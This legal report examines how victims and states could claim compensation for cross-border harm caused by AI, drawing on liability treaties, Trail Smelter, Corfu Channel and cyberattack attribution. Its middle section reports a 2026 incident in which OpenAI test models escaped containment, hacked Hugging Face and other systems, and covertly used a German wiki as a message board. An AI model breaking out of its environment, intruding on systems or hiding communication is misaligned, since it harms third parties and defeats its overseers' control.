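# International liability for AI catastrophes that cross borders

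## How a claim for cross-border harm can be made

International liability law determines who must pay when an activity in one country injures people or damages property in another. Lawyers call this transboundary harm, and the term also covers harm from activities under a state's control but outside its territory. Governments have written liability treaties for falling satellites, reactor accidents, tanker spills and genetically modified organisms, usually after a disaster or in fear of one, but they have written none for harm caused by AI. This gap matters more now that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can act on computer systems in any country without a person directing each step.

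### Four routes to payment

There are, in principle, four ways to get compensation for transboundary harm. Governments can use two of them, and victims can use the other two themselves.

| Route | Who claims, and from whom | Where | What the claimant must prove | Open for AI harm today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A state, from another state | Negotiation, or an international court or tribunal if both states consent | Conduct that counts as the other state's own, a breach of international law, and resulting harm | Yes |
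| State liability without breach | A state, from another state | Diplomatic channels, then any body the treaty provides | Harm, and a cause that the treaty covers | No treaty |
| Civil liability convention | Victims, from a private operator | The national courts that the treaty designates | Harm, and a cause that the treaty covers | No treaty |
| Ordinary national law | Victims, usually from a company | Any national court that accepts the case | Usually fault or a defective product, plus harm and causation | Yes, with rules that vary by country |

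State responsibility is the duty of a state to remedy the harm caused by its breach of international law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, finished the standard statement of the rules in 2001. Under those rules, a claimant must first establish attribution, meaning that the conduct of a person or body counts legally as the act of a state, and then show that the act broke an obligation. A private company's conduct normally cannot be attributed to a state, so a claim about a private company tends to rest on the government's own failure to supervise it. The government is held to due diligence, a standard of care that requires a reasonable effort to prevent harm. A government that made that effort is not liable on this basis, however large the harm.

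Governments also disagree about what counts as a breach. Lawfare reports that France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure as a violation of sovereignty, whatever its effects, while other states take different positions. The victims are not parties to the case. Their government decides whether to claim for their losses, and can generally do so only after they have tried the other state's courts. International law does not firmly oblige it to give them the compensation it collects.

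State liability without breach is a state's duty to pay for harm from a lawful activity, and it exists only where a treaty creates it. The standard example is the Space Liability Convention of 1972. If a satellite falls on a town, the launching state must pay for the damage even if the launch was lawful and everyone was careful. Victims don't have to show that the government took too little care, which is presumably also why governments have accepted so little liability of this kind.

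A civil liability convention makes a private operator pay victims through national courts under uniform rules. The operator is whoever the treaty makes liable, such as the company running a nuclear plant or the owner of an oil tanker. These treaties settle in advance many questions that lawyers would otherwise dispute for years, including which courts may hear the case, whether the victim must prove fault, and whether courts in other member states must enforce the judgment. Operators usually get something in return, such as a liability cap, which limits what they must pay for one incident. Some treaties also use channelling, which places all liability on the operator and bars claims against everyone else.

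Where no convention applies, victims sue under ordinary national law, typically for negligence or product liability. If the victim is foreign, the court must also accept jurisdiction and decide which country's law governs. A victim who wins may then have to ask a second country's courts to enforce the judgment against the defendant's assets there. If the defendant is a foreign government, sovereign immunity, the rule that a state generally cannot be sued in another state's courts, will often stop the case at the outset.

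Claimants can use these routes at the same time. A government might bring a claim against the developer's home state while its hospitals sue the developer, but nobody is entitled to collect twice for the same loss.

### Fault, strict liability and absolute liability

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. This is hard when the evidence is in the defendant's own files. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove fault, though the defendant usually keeps some defences, such as war or sabotage by a third party. Absolute liability also requires no proof of fault, and it allows almost no defences. For example, under the Space Liability Convention, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground except to the extent that the claimant's side caused it deliberately or through gross negligence.

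The difference could matter a good deal for AI. Suppose a criminal steals a model and uses it to attack a power grid. A developer under strict liability with a sabotage defence might owe nothing, whereas under absolute liability it would pay. (Treaty drafters have not used the words consistently. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear damage describes the operator's liability as "absolute" and then excuses damage from armed conflict.)

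The victim must prove causation under either standard. This requires technical attribution, which means using evidence to identify the system or person that caused an event.

Winning a claim does not guarantee payment. A company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left. Many liability treaties therefore require operators to hold insurance or another financial guarantee in advance. Operators can only buy the cover that insurers offer, which is one reason drafters so often pair compulsory insurance with a cap on liability.

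### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Two of the four routes depend on a treaty, which binds a state only if that state consents to it. After negotiators adopt the text, governments sign it. Signing normally shows support and an intention to proceed to ratification, a formal declaration of consent that in many countries needs a vote in parliament. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not have to carry out the treaty's terms. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

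Even ratification achieves little until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications and sometimes also a minimum share of the industry among the ratifying states. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, needed 35 ratifications or accessions. States adopted it in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it.

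Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and it normally covers only events that happen after it takes effect for them. A generous AI liability convention would therefore do little for victims if the developer's home state stayed out. A convention adopted in response to a catastrophe would not cover that catastrophe unless its members expressly agreed that it should. In some countries, including the United Kingdom, judges cannot apply a treaty's compensation rules until parliament has written them into national law.

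### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) described this as an unprecedented cyber incident. The test measured hacking ability, so some of the models' usual safeguards had been switched off, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

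The dates of the attack on Hugging Face matter for claims. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not know which model was behind it. It had reported the matter to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

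Five days passed between the victim's disclosure and the public identification of the source, and OpenAI took twelve days from the start of the main attack to find out. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events but, as Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out, still could not identify the model, and confirmation came only from OpenAI's investigation. So a victim with strong technical staff and good logs learned whom it might sue because the potential defendant told it. It is not clear that the law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not apply, partly because the breach caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury.

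Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then said that the company would not take legal action "at this time".

If the victim had sued, the argument would have been about fault. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* collects the views of several American law professors. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same thing, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says some people want strict liability for developers whose agents break out, while others would ask whether the developer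 was negligent or the accident unforeseeable. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects later victims to find it easier to prove that a developer could have foreseen such an incident, now that one has happened.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that was not the victim of the hack, sued OpenAI in a California state court. The group seeks no damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. It wants an order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, and it bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to dealing with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST still has to connect the agents' conduct to people. It alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with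 actual knowledge or in wilful blindness, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A California statute, AB 316, helps LASST on one point because it prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A victim suing in another country could not count on a similar rule.

In August, Alabama's attorney general also issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A foreign government could not simply issue a subpoena to a company in California.

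The incident is a weak precedent for transboundary harm. Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is an American company, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* places it in New York, so the dispute between the two firms is domestic. OpenAI reported that its models also got into four accounts on four other services, but it did not name the services or their countries. Two separate episodes have more of a foreign element. The LASST complaint lists attacks by OpenAI agents on Australian government websites. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board for two months, which the company reported to the European Commission. Nothing was missing from the wiki afterwards and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so there is little to claim for.

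### The test case

Real incidents do not yet provide the facts needed to test the law of cross-border disasters, so the test has to use a hypothetical one.

A private company in State A builds a frontier AI model, runs it on servers in State B, and sells it to a customer in State C. The model disables hospitals and payment systems in 40 states. Two thousand people die, and the losses come to $300 billion. In a variant, State A owns the developer.

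Spread evenly, the harm would be 50 deaths and $7.5 billion in losses for each injured state. That is enough for a government to care about, and more than many could easily absorb. The victims would range from bereaved families to central banks, and a procedure that suits one may be useless to the other. Much of the $300 billion would probably be business lost when payments stopped, rather than physical damage. Many legal systems are reluctant to compensate financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage.

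Each of the three states has a different connection to the harm. State A could have regulated the developer, State B had the servers on its territory, and State C was home to the customer who used the model. If the developer does not own the servers, three companies are also involved, and a liability treaty would have to specify which of them is the operator. That choice is fairly obvious for a nuclear plant. It is harder for an AI model, because the developer knows the most about the model, the customer decides what to use it for, and the server company may be the only one able to switch it off.

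The hypothetical leaves open whether anyone was careless. If the developer skipped basic precautions and State A ignored warnings, a negligence claim against the developer and a due diligence claim against State A both look promising. If everyone behaved reasonably and the model still caused the harm, those claims fail, and the victims need a rule that does not depend on fault. If State A owns the developer, as in the variant, the developer's conduct might count as State A's own act. The developer could also plead sovereign immunity when the victims sue it abroad.

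## The duty of states to prevent harm from their territory

When a private company causes transboundary harm, a claim against its government normally rests on the government's own failure to supervise the company. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, confirmed this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A claimant who can show such a failure does not also need to show that the company was acting for the state.

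In the test case, the injured states would therefore argue about what State A's government did or failed to do before the catastrophe. They would rely on the no-harm rule, under which a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious harm in another state. The rule is part of customary international law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Custom generally binds every state, so State A could not escape the rule by refusing to sign a treaty. It is much less certain that a rule developed for smoke, sea mines and river pollution also covers software.

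### The cases behind the rule

In the 1920s a private company's lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926, and the company paid some of the local farmers. The US government took the matter up with Canada in 1927. Under a 1935 treaty, Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and agreed to let a three-member tribunal deal with the rest.

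The two awards, printed in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), gave the United States another $78,000 and put the smelter under permanent emission controls. They also contain the best-known statement of the no-harm rule, which is that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

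The Trail Smelter ruling is weaker support for a claim over AI harm than its frequent citation suggests. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution and relied mainly on US Supreme Court cases between American states. Canada had also accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 treaty, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the Canadian government had been careless.

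In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it.

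In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about them. But the Court let Britain prove knowledge by inference, since a victim state can seldom collect direct evidence in territory that another state controls. The same approach would help the victims of an AI catastrophe, who would need documents held by the developer and by regulators in the state where the harm originated. Proving knowledge did not help Britain collect compensation, however. The Court awarded it about £844,000, and the two countries settled only in 1992, for $2 million.

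The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 again concerned private industry. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by not informing the river's joint commission before authorising them, but found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It awarded Argentina no money, and the mill already running stayed open. Later claimants have found the reasoning more useful than the result. The Court held that a state must enforce its rules with some vigilance as well as adopt them, and that a state has not taken due care if it skips an environmental impact assessment for a project that may do significant harm across a border.

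In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted what was then the fullest general statement of the duty, its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles require a state to authorise such activities in advance, assess their risks, and notify and consult the states that might suffer. They cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, and the test case might well fall into the second category. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also leave open who pays if harm occurs despite proper care, which the Commission addressed separately in its 2006 principles on the allocation of loss.

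In its climate opinion, the Court extended the duty of prevention to the whole climate system, even though every country contributes to the damage and no single source explains it. The Court rejected the argument, made by some governments, that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as the fumes from the Trail smelter. The opinion is not binding, but it is the Court's most detailed account so far of what due diligence involves.

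### What due diligence requires

How much effort due diligence requires of a state depends first on what the state knew or should have known. According to the climate opinion, governments must actively look for the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and they may not disregard plausible signs of danger because the science is incomplete. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, International Law Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) links this "ought to have known" test to the vigilance expected of good government and adds that states should be expected to know more as technology improves.

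The standard also depends on a state's capacity. A rich state with working institutions must do more than a poor one, and a state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on the relevant science may not be at fault for failing to prevent the harm. State A probably could not use that excuse, because a country that is home to a frontier AI developer is likely to have engineers who could explain the risks to its government.

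Some of the required steps are procedural. A state must assess the risk before the activity goes ahead, and must notify and consult other states where this is necessary to work out how to prevent the harm. These duties are separate from the duty to prevent harm, so a state can breach them even if nobody proves that the activity did any damage. In Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to Argentina but not its substantive ones.

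The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" because the risk was beyond scientific dispute. Judges may also measure a state's conduct against international standards, including non-binding ones.

### Causation and reparation

A state can be responsible for a breach that caused no harm, and a court can then declare the breach and order the state to end it. To obtain compensation, the claimant must prove damage and what the climate opinion calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court will not presume this link. But other contributing causes do not by themselves relieve a state of responsibility, and if several states were at fault, the victim can claim against any one of them.

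In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the dispute about causation was mostly scientific. American experts generally blamed sulphur dioxide for the dying trees, while Canadian experts generally blamed insects, drought, bad logging and fire. The tribunal thought the witnesses on both sides were honest but might have somewhat overemphasized their own explanations. It found the automatic gas recorders that the two governments had installed more useful, and used their data to work out its own theory of how the gas travelled. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the logs of what a model did. Victims would have some of these logs, and the developer and the server company would have the rest.

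When a claim rests on an omission, the claimant must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It awarded Bosnia no compensation because, although Serbia had failed to use its influence over the killers, the judges could not conclude that using it would have averted the genocide. This may be the most damaging precedent for a claim that a government failed to supervise an AI developer.

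A state whose breach causes damage owes full reparation, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the breach. If it cannot restore what was lost, it must pay compensation for any loss to the other state or its nationals that can be valued in money. A court may also order satisfaction, such as an apology or a formal declaration of wrongdoing.

The Court first set compensation for environmental damage in 2018, in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland that turned out to belong to Costa Rica, felling nearly 300 trees and clearing about six hectares of vegetation. Costa Rica claimed $6.7 million, including about $2.9 million for environmental damage. It had calculated the environmental part by pricing separately what the wetland provided, including timber, clean air and protection against natural hazards, and projecting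 the losses over 50 years. The judges didn't accept that every loss would last that long. They valued the damaged ecosystem as a whole, and awarded $120,000 for what it could no longer provide and $2,708 for restoration. Another $236,032 repaid Costa Rica's expenses. With interest, the total came to about $379,000, less than 6% of the claim, and Nicaragua paid within weeks.

That case was in some ways easy because Nicaragua itself was responsible for the digging, so Costa Rica didn't have to prove a failure to supervise anyone.

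Larger awards are possible. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its part in a war there. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The evidence did not allow exact figures, so the judges set a single sum for each broad type of damage. They awarded $225 million for harm to people, including 10,000 to 15,000 deaths.

The rules on the amount of compensation may become clearer, because the International Law Commission is also working on that subject. Its special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, has written a first report, which Oyarzábal (2026) welcomed in *Statement on the First Report on Compensation*.

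### Whether the duty covers frontier AI

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that international law applies regardless of the technology involved, so states must take care over AI just as they must over environmental or health hazards. They rely on the no-harm rule and on the *Corfu Channel* principle, which requires a state to act against conduct on its territory, including private conduct, that it knows or should know violates the rights of other states. In their view, a state may be liable for failing to prevent harm caused by an AI error even if no individual can be held accountable.

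*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. The duty would cover both malfunctions and misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states.

Some doubt that a general duty of this kind exists. Neil McDonald concluded in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in 2019 that a state must exercise due diligence only where a specific rule requires it, and that this rule determines how much care the state must take. On this view, a claimant cannot apply the standard from environmental law to AI without first finding a rule about the kind of harm that AI does. States have similarly disagreed for years about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, and UNIDIR notes that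 they still do.

Coco and Dias partly agree with the sceptics. They too treat due diligence as a standard attached to a "patchwork" of separate obligations, but they think the patchwork already covers AI.

According to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2025), the Commission added the topic to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports. The notes to a Ridings lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast include the question of whether the Court has "opened the door" to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. The first report, which the Commission debated in July 2026, is a survey and does not settle the matter. In that debate, Oyarzábal warned against using environmental law as a template for other areas of law and said that the Commission might find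 no general rule. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already abandoned its own study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields. Guidance that a court could apply to AI is probably years away.

A claimant would also have to show that the rules cover the type of harm suffered. The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and the Commission's commentary excludes the effects of monetary and economic policy. Deaths in a hospital seem physical enough, even if the cause was transmitted as data. A week-long payment system failure is a much harder case. The *Corfu Channel* principle has no such limit, but it does require a violation of another state's rights, and governments disagree about whether unauthorised access to computers is one. The climate opinion does not settle this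 either, since it describes a duty to prevent harm to the environment. But it traces that duty to *Corfu Channel*, which involved harm to sailors and warships, and this is probably the best argument that the underlying rule was never purely environmental.

It is getting easier to prove that a state knew of the risk. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could hardly say that nobody had imagined an AI system attacking outside computers on its own. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. In a lawsuit, the same warnings would be evidence of what governments had heard. State A could reply that it had heard only that AI might be dangerous in general, whereas Albania knew about particular mines in a particular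 strait. The Just Security post similarly acknowledges that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and that AI agents may behave unpredictably. State A's reply has some force under *Corfu Channel* but less under the duty of prevention, because the purpose of a risk assessment is to turn a general worry into specific knowledge.

The least settled question is how much care a state must take. Coco and Dias propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. These are sensible measures, but governments have not agreed on them as a minimum. In the climate case, the Court could draw on detailed treaties and decades of scientific reports. For AI, there are non-binding texts such as the OECD's AI principles and the G7's code of conduct, and most of their recommendations are so general that a government could follow them without stopping anything.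 The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI may eventually supply the shared evidence that made the climate standard strict.

### Consent to the Court's jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. A state can consent in advance to a broad range of cases by filing a declaration, which fewer than half of the UN's members have done. It can also join a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, or agree to submit a single dispute. Every case described above depended on consent of one of these kinds. Argentina, for example, could sue Uruguay because their river treaty allowed it. Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction by letter, but later denied that the judges could set the amount of compensation and did not take part in that stage.

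The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, have not given general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States filed a declaration of consent in 1946 but ended it in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua sued over US support for armed rebels. It now appears before the Court only under particular treaties or by agreement. The People's Republic of China has never filed a declaration, and when it joins a treaty it usually opts out of any clause that would send disputes to the Court. No treaty in force gives the Court jurisdiction over AI disputes in general, so an injured state would have to fit its claim into a treaty about something else.

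The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, without the consent of the states involved. The Court could clarify the duty for all states, but it could not order any state to pay compensation. If a state refuses to comply with a binding judgment, the winning state can turn to the Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

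### The claim against State A

Suppose State A had no law on frontier AI, and its officials had ignored a written warning from the developer's own engineers. The 40 injured states would have a serious argument that State A failed to take due care. Suppose instead that State A licensed the developer and required independent tests, and the model passed them all. The claim would then probably fail, regardless of how many people died. A real case would more likely fall in between, with a law that looked adequate and an agency with too few staff to enforce it. The claimants' best authority would then be *Pulp Mills*, in which the Court insisted on vigilant enforcement.

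They would still have to prove that better supervision would have prevented the catastrophe. They might be able to do so if a standard test would have exposed the fault. If the model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, or if nobody can explain what it did, State A would cite the Srebrenica judgment, and the court might declare that State A had broken the law without ordering it to pay compensation.

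The amount is also doubtful. Under the Congo award, even if the whole $225 million had been for deaths, each death would have brought at most $22,500. At that rate, 2,000 deaths would bring $45 million. The comparison is crude, because poor evidence reduced that award and hospitals keep better records than armies do. Trail is an unhelpful precedent for recovering the $300 billion in losses. The tribunal refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote and uncertain". A shop that could not take payments because the model had disabled the payment system would have a more direct claim, but its suppliers, and their suppliers, might not.

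State B, which hosts the servers, might be easier to bring a claim against. It may have known nothing about the model before the attack. But once injured governments told it which data centre the attack was coming from, it would have the knowledge and power to act. If it then left the servers running for another day, the claimants could argue with some confidence that it could have prevented that day's harm.

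## When an act counts as the state's own: lessons from cyber operations

A government accused of failing to supervise an AI developer can reply that it took reasonable care. That defense is much weaker if the developer's conduct counts as the government's own, because the dispute is then about what the government did rather than how hard it tried to stop someone else. Cyber attacks are probably the best guide to how legal attribution would work for AI, because they also cross borders through networks and often come from people whose link to a government is unclear.

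### The attribution rules

The International Law Commission set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including ministries, courts, armed forces and intelligence agencies, is the state's own conduct. Article 5 adds outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for the company's use of those powers but not for its ticket sales. Under Article 7, a state also answers for organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey orders while acting in their official capacity.

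Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and groups counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Merely applauding an attack on a rival does not count as adopting it. The usual example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the militants who stormed the building were not acting for Iran at first, but that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to continue it.

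### How much control is enough

In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the ICJ held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for the contras' own violations of the laws of war. To hold it responsible for those, the Court would have needed proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible when a smaller group of men mined Nicaraguan ports, because American agents had paid, instructed and supervised them.

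The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (1999), found this test unpersuasive when it decided the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. It saw no reason to require the same high degree of control in every case. If a state uses a lone individual or an unorganised crowd, the claimant must show that the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. If it uses an organised group with a chain of command, "overall control" is enough. In practice, the state must help plan and coordinate the group's activities as well as pay for them. The state is then responsible for whatever the group does, even against instructions. Otherwise, the ICTY reasoned, states could escape responsibility by having private people do what officials should not.

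The ICJ rejected the looser test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica genocide. According to the ICJ summary of that judgment, the claimant must show that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. Serbia had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers, but this did not automatically make them its organs. A group can also count as a state organ, whatever its formal status, if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument, but the Bosnian Serb forces had too much autonomy to qualify.

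Rowe (2025), in *In Search of Lost Crime*, argues that the ICJ's approach is too restrictive and that the court should adopt the overall control test for armed conflicts. Even if it did, peacetime hacking would presumably stay under the stricter test, so a claimant would need evidence about the particular hack, not just about the hackers' relationship with their sponsor.

### Tracing an attack, accusing a state and proving a case

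Technical attribution starts from code, servers and methods, and it can go wrong because attackers imitate each other. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. Even correct attribution may identify only a machine or a group of hackers, and any link to a government must then be shown separately.

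A political accusation is a government's public statement that another state was responsible. Governments base these statements partly on secret intelligence, and the United States and Britain maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish the evidence. A court would need to see some evidence, and in the Srebrenica case the ICJ required it to be "fully conclusive", although it might accept less for a charge less grave than genocide. A government can therefore correctly accuse its attacker in public and still be unable to prove its claim in court.

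### Sony, WannaCry and NotPetya

The three best-known accusations all followed attacks that did serious damage abroad.

| Attack | Estimated losses | State accused | Legal rule the accusers named | Compensation from that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | At least $15 million by Sony's count; outside estimates up to $200 million | North Korea, by the United States | None | None |
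| WannaCry, May 2017 | From hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | North Korea, by the United States, Britain and others | None | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | Russia, by Britain, the United States and others | None, though Britain mentioned Ukraine's sovereignty | None |

The Sony attackers wanted to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea. *Duties Owed*, Walton's 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that they destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers and leaked thousands of confidential documents. The FBI linked the code, infrastructure and design to earlier attacks that it believed were North Korean, but some outside experts disputed the link. Secretary of State John Kerry said that North Korea had "violated international norms". President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a term with no meaning in international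 law. A White House spokesman suggested that North Korea could admit its culpability and compensate Sony, but North Korea denied involvement and the United States brought no claim.

WannaCry is the closest of the three to the test case. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded ransom. In England, hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Merck eventually got money from its own insurers. They had refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded warlike acts, but they lost in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023 and settled in January 2024.

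The United States responded to all three attacks with sanctions and criminal charges against named individuals. Those measures may deter some hackers, but they do not compensate the victims.

### Where states disagree

Accusing states had a reason not to name a rule, since it would also apply to their own operations. Walton notes that most states have been unwilling to accept a strict ban on cross-border intrusions, partly because it might restrict their own covert intelligence work.

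The main dispute is over sovereignty. France and the African Union take the strictest view, that any unauthorised access is a violation. Germany also regards sovereignty as a binding rule, but only for effects above a certain threshold. Britain accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it creates a separate prohibition for cyber operations. In its view, an operation that is not a use of force is unlawful mainly if it amounts to intervention, meaning coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Britain's attorney general explained this position in May 2018, three months after the Foreign Office said the NotPetya cyberattack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty.

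The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by international experts commissioned by NATO's cyber defence centre, supports the view that sovereignty is a rule. Its second edition, from 2017, says a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function serious enough to require repairs. The experts could not agree about lesser effects. The manual is influential but not legally binding.

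The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, from 2013, stated a duty of due diligence: a state must not knowingly let others use cyber infrastructure on its territory for acts that unlawfully harm other states. The Netherlands, Estonia and Japan are among the states that accept such a duty as law. Israel and New Zealand have expressed doubts. In 2015 a UN group of government experts could agree only that states "should not knowingly" allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts. This norm is voluntary and rather circular, because states have not agreed which cyber operations are wrongful.

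### Walton's proposal: pay first, argue about breach later

Walton's argument starts from this lack of a clear rule. Most cyber attacks do too little physical damage to be a use of force, and many are not coercive enough to be intervention. In 2014, an attack that Walton attributes to Iran caused the Sands casino company more than $40 million in damage but had no broader political impact. If no rule was broken, the victim has no remedy under the law of state responsibility, even when the attacker is known.

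The next premise is that international law already contains a general duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm. Walton finds this duty in the *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* decisions and argues that it was never limited to pollution. In 1968, for instance, Switzerland accepted liability to Liechtenstein after Swiss artillery mistakenly fired shells across the border.

On Walton's reading, causing harm is enough to trigger this duty to pay, and a state breaks international law only if it then refuses. Until then, the injured state may not take countermeasures, which are retaliatory steps that would otherwise be illegal. Governments could therefore pay without admitting wrongdoing.

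The last step is to set the standard of care. Walton proposes absolute liability for attacks attributable to a state, because a state can always choose not to attack. For attacks that private people launch from its territory, which are harder to stop, he proposes due diligence. Due diligence would also apply where nobody can confidently attribute the attack to the state.

One might object that liability without breach was designed for the accidental side effects of useful activities, and that it is perverse to call a deliberate attack lawful until the attacking state fails to pay compensation. Walton replies that courts find it hard to establish what a state intended, and that state responsibility does not generally require intent either. It would be odd if a state could avoid liability without breach, the milder remedy, by showing that it meant to do the damage.

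States could flood each other with trivial claims, or present enormous ones for lost business. Walton would exclude harm that states normally tolerate, including routine espionage, and would deny recovery to states that had not made reasonable efforts to protect themselves. Non-physical damage would count if it was serious enough. Covering such damage goes further than the Commission's articles on preventing harm, and would help the victims of a payment system failure. But the threshold is vague, and a court would have to invent most of it.

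For enforcement, Walton points to voluntary payments, arbitration, the ICJ and suits in national courts. All but the last depend on the accused state's cooperation. In national courts, that state can usually claim sovereign immunity. A UN convention that is not in force would relax this immunity for injuries in the country where the suit is brought, but only if the person responsible was there at the time, which excludes someone hacking from abroad.

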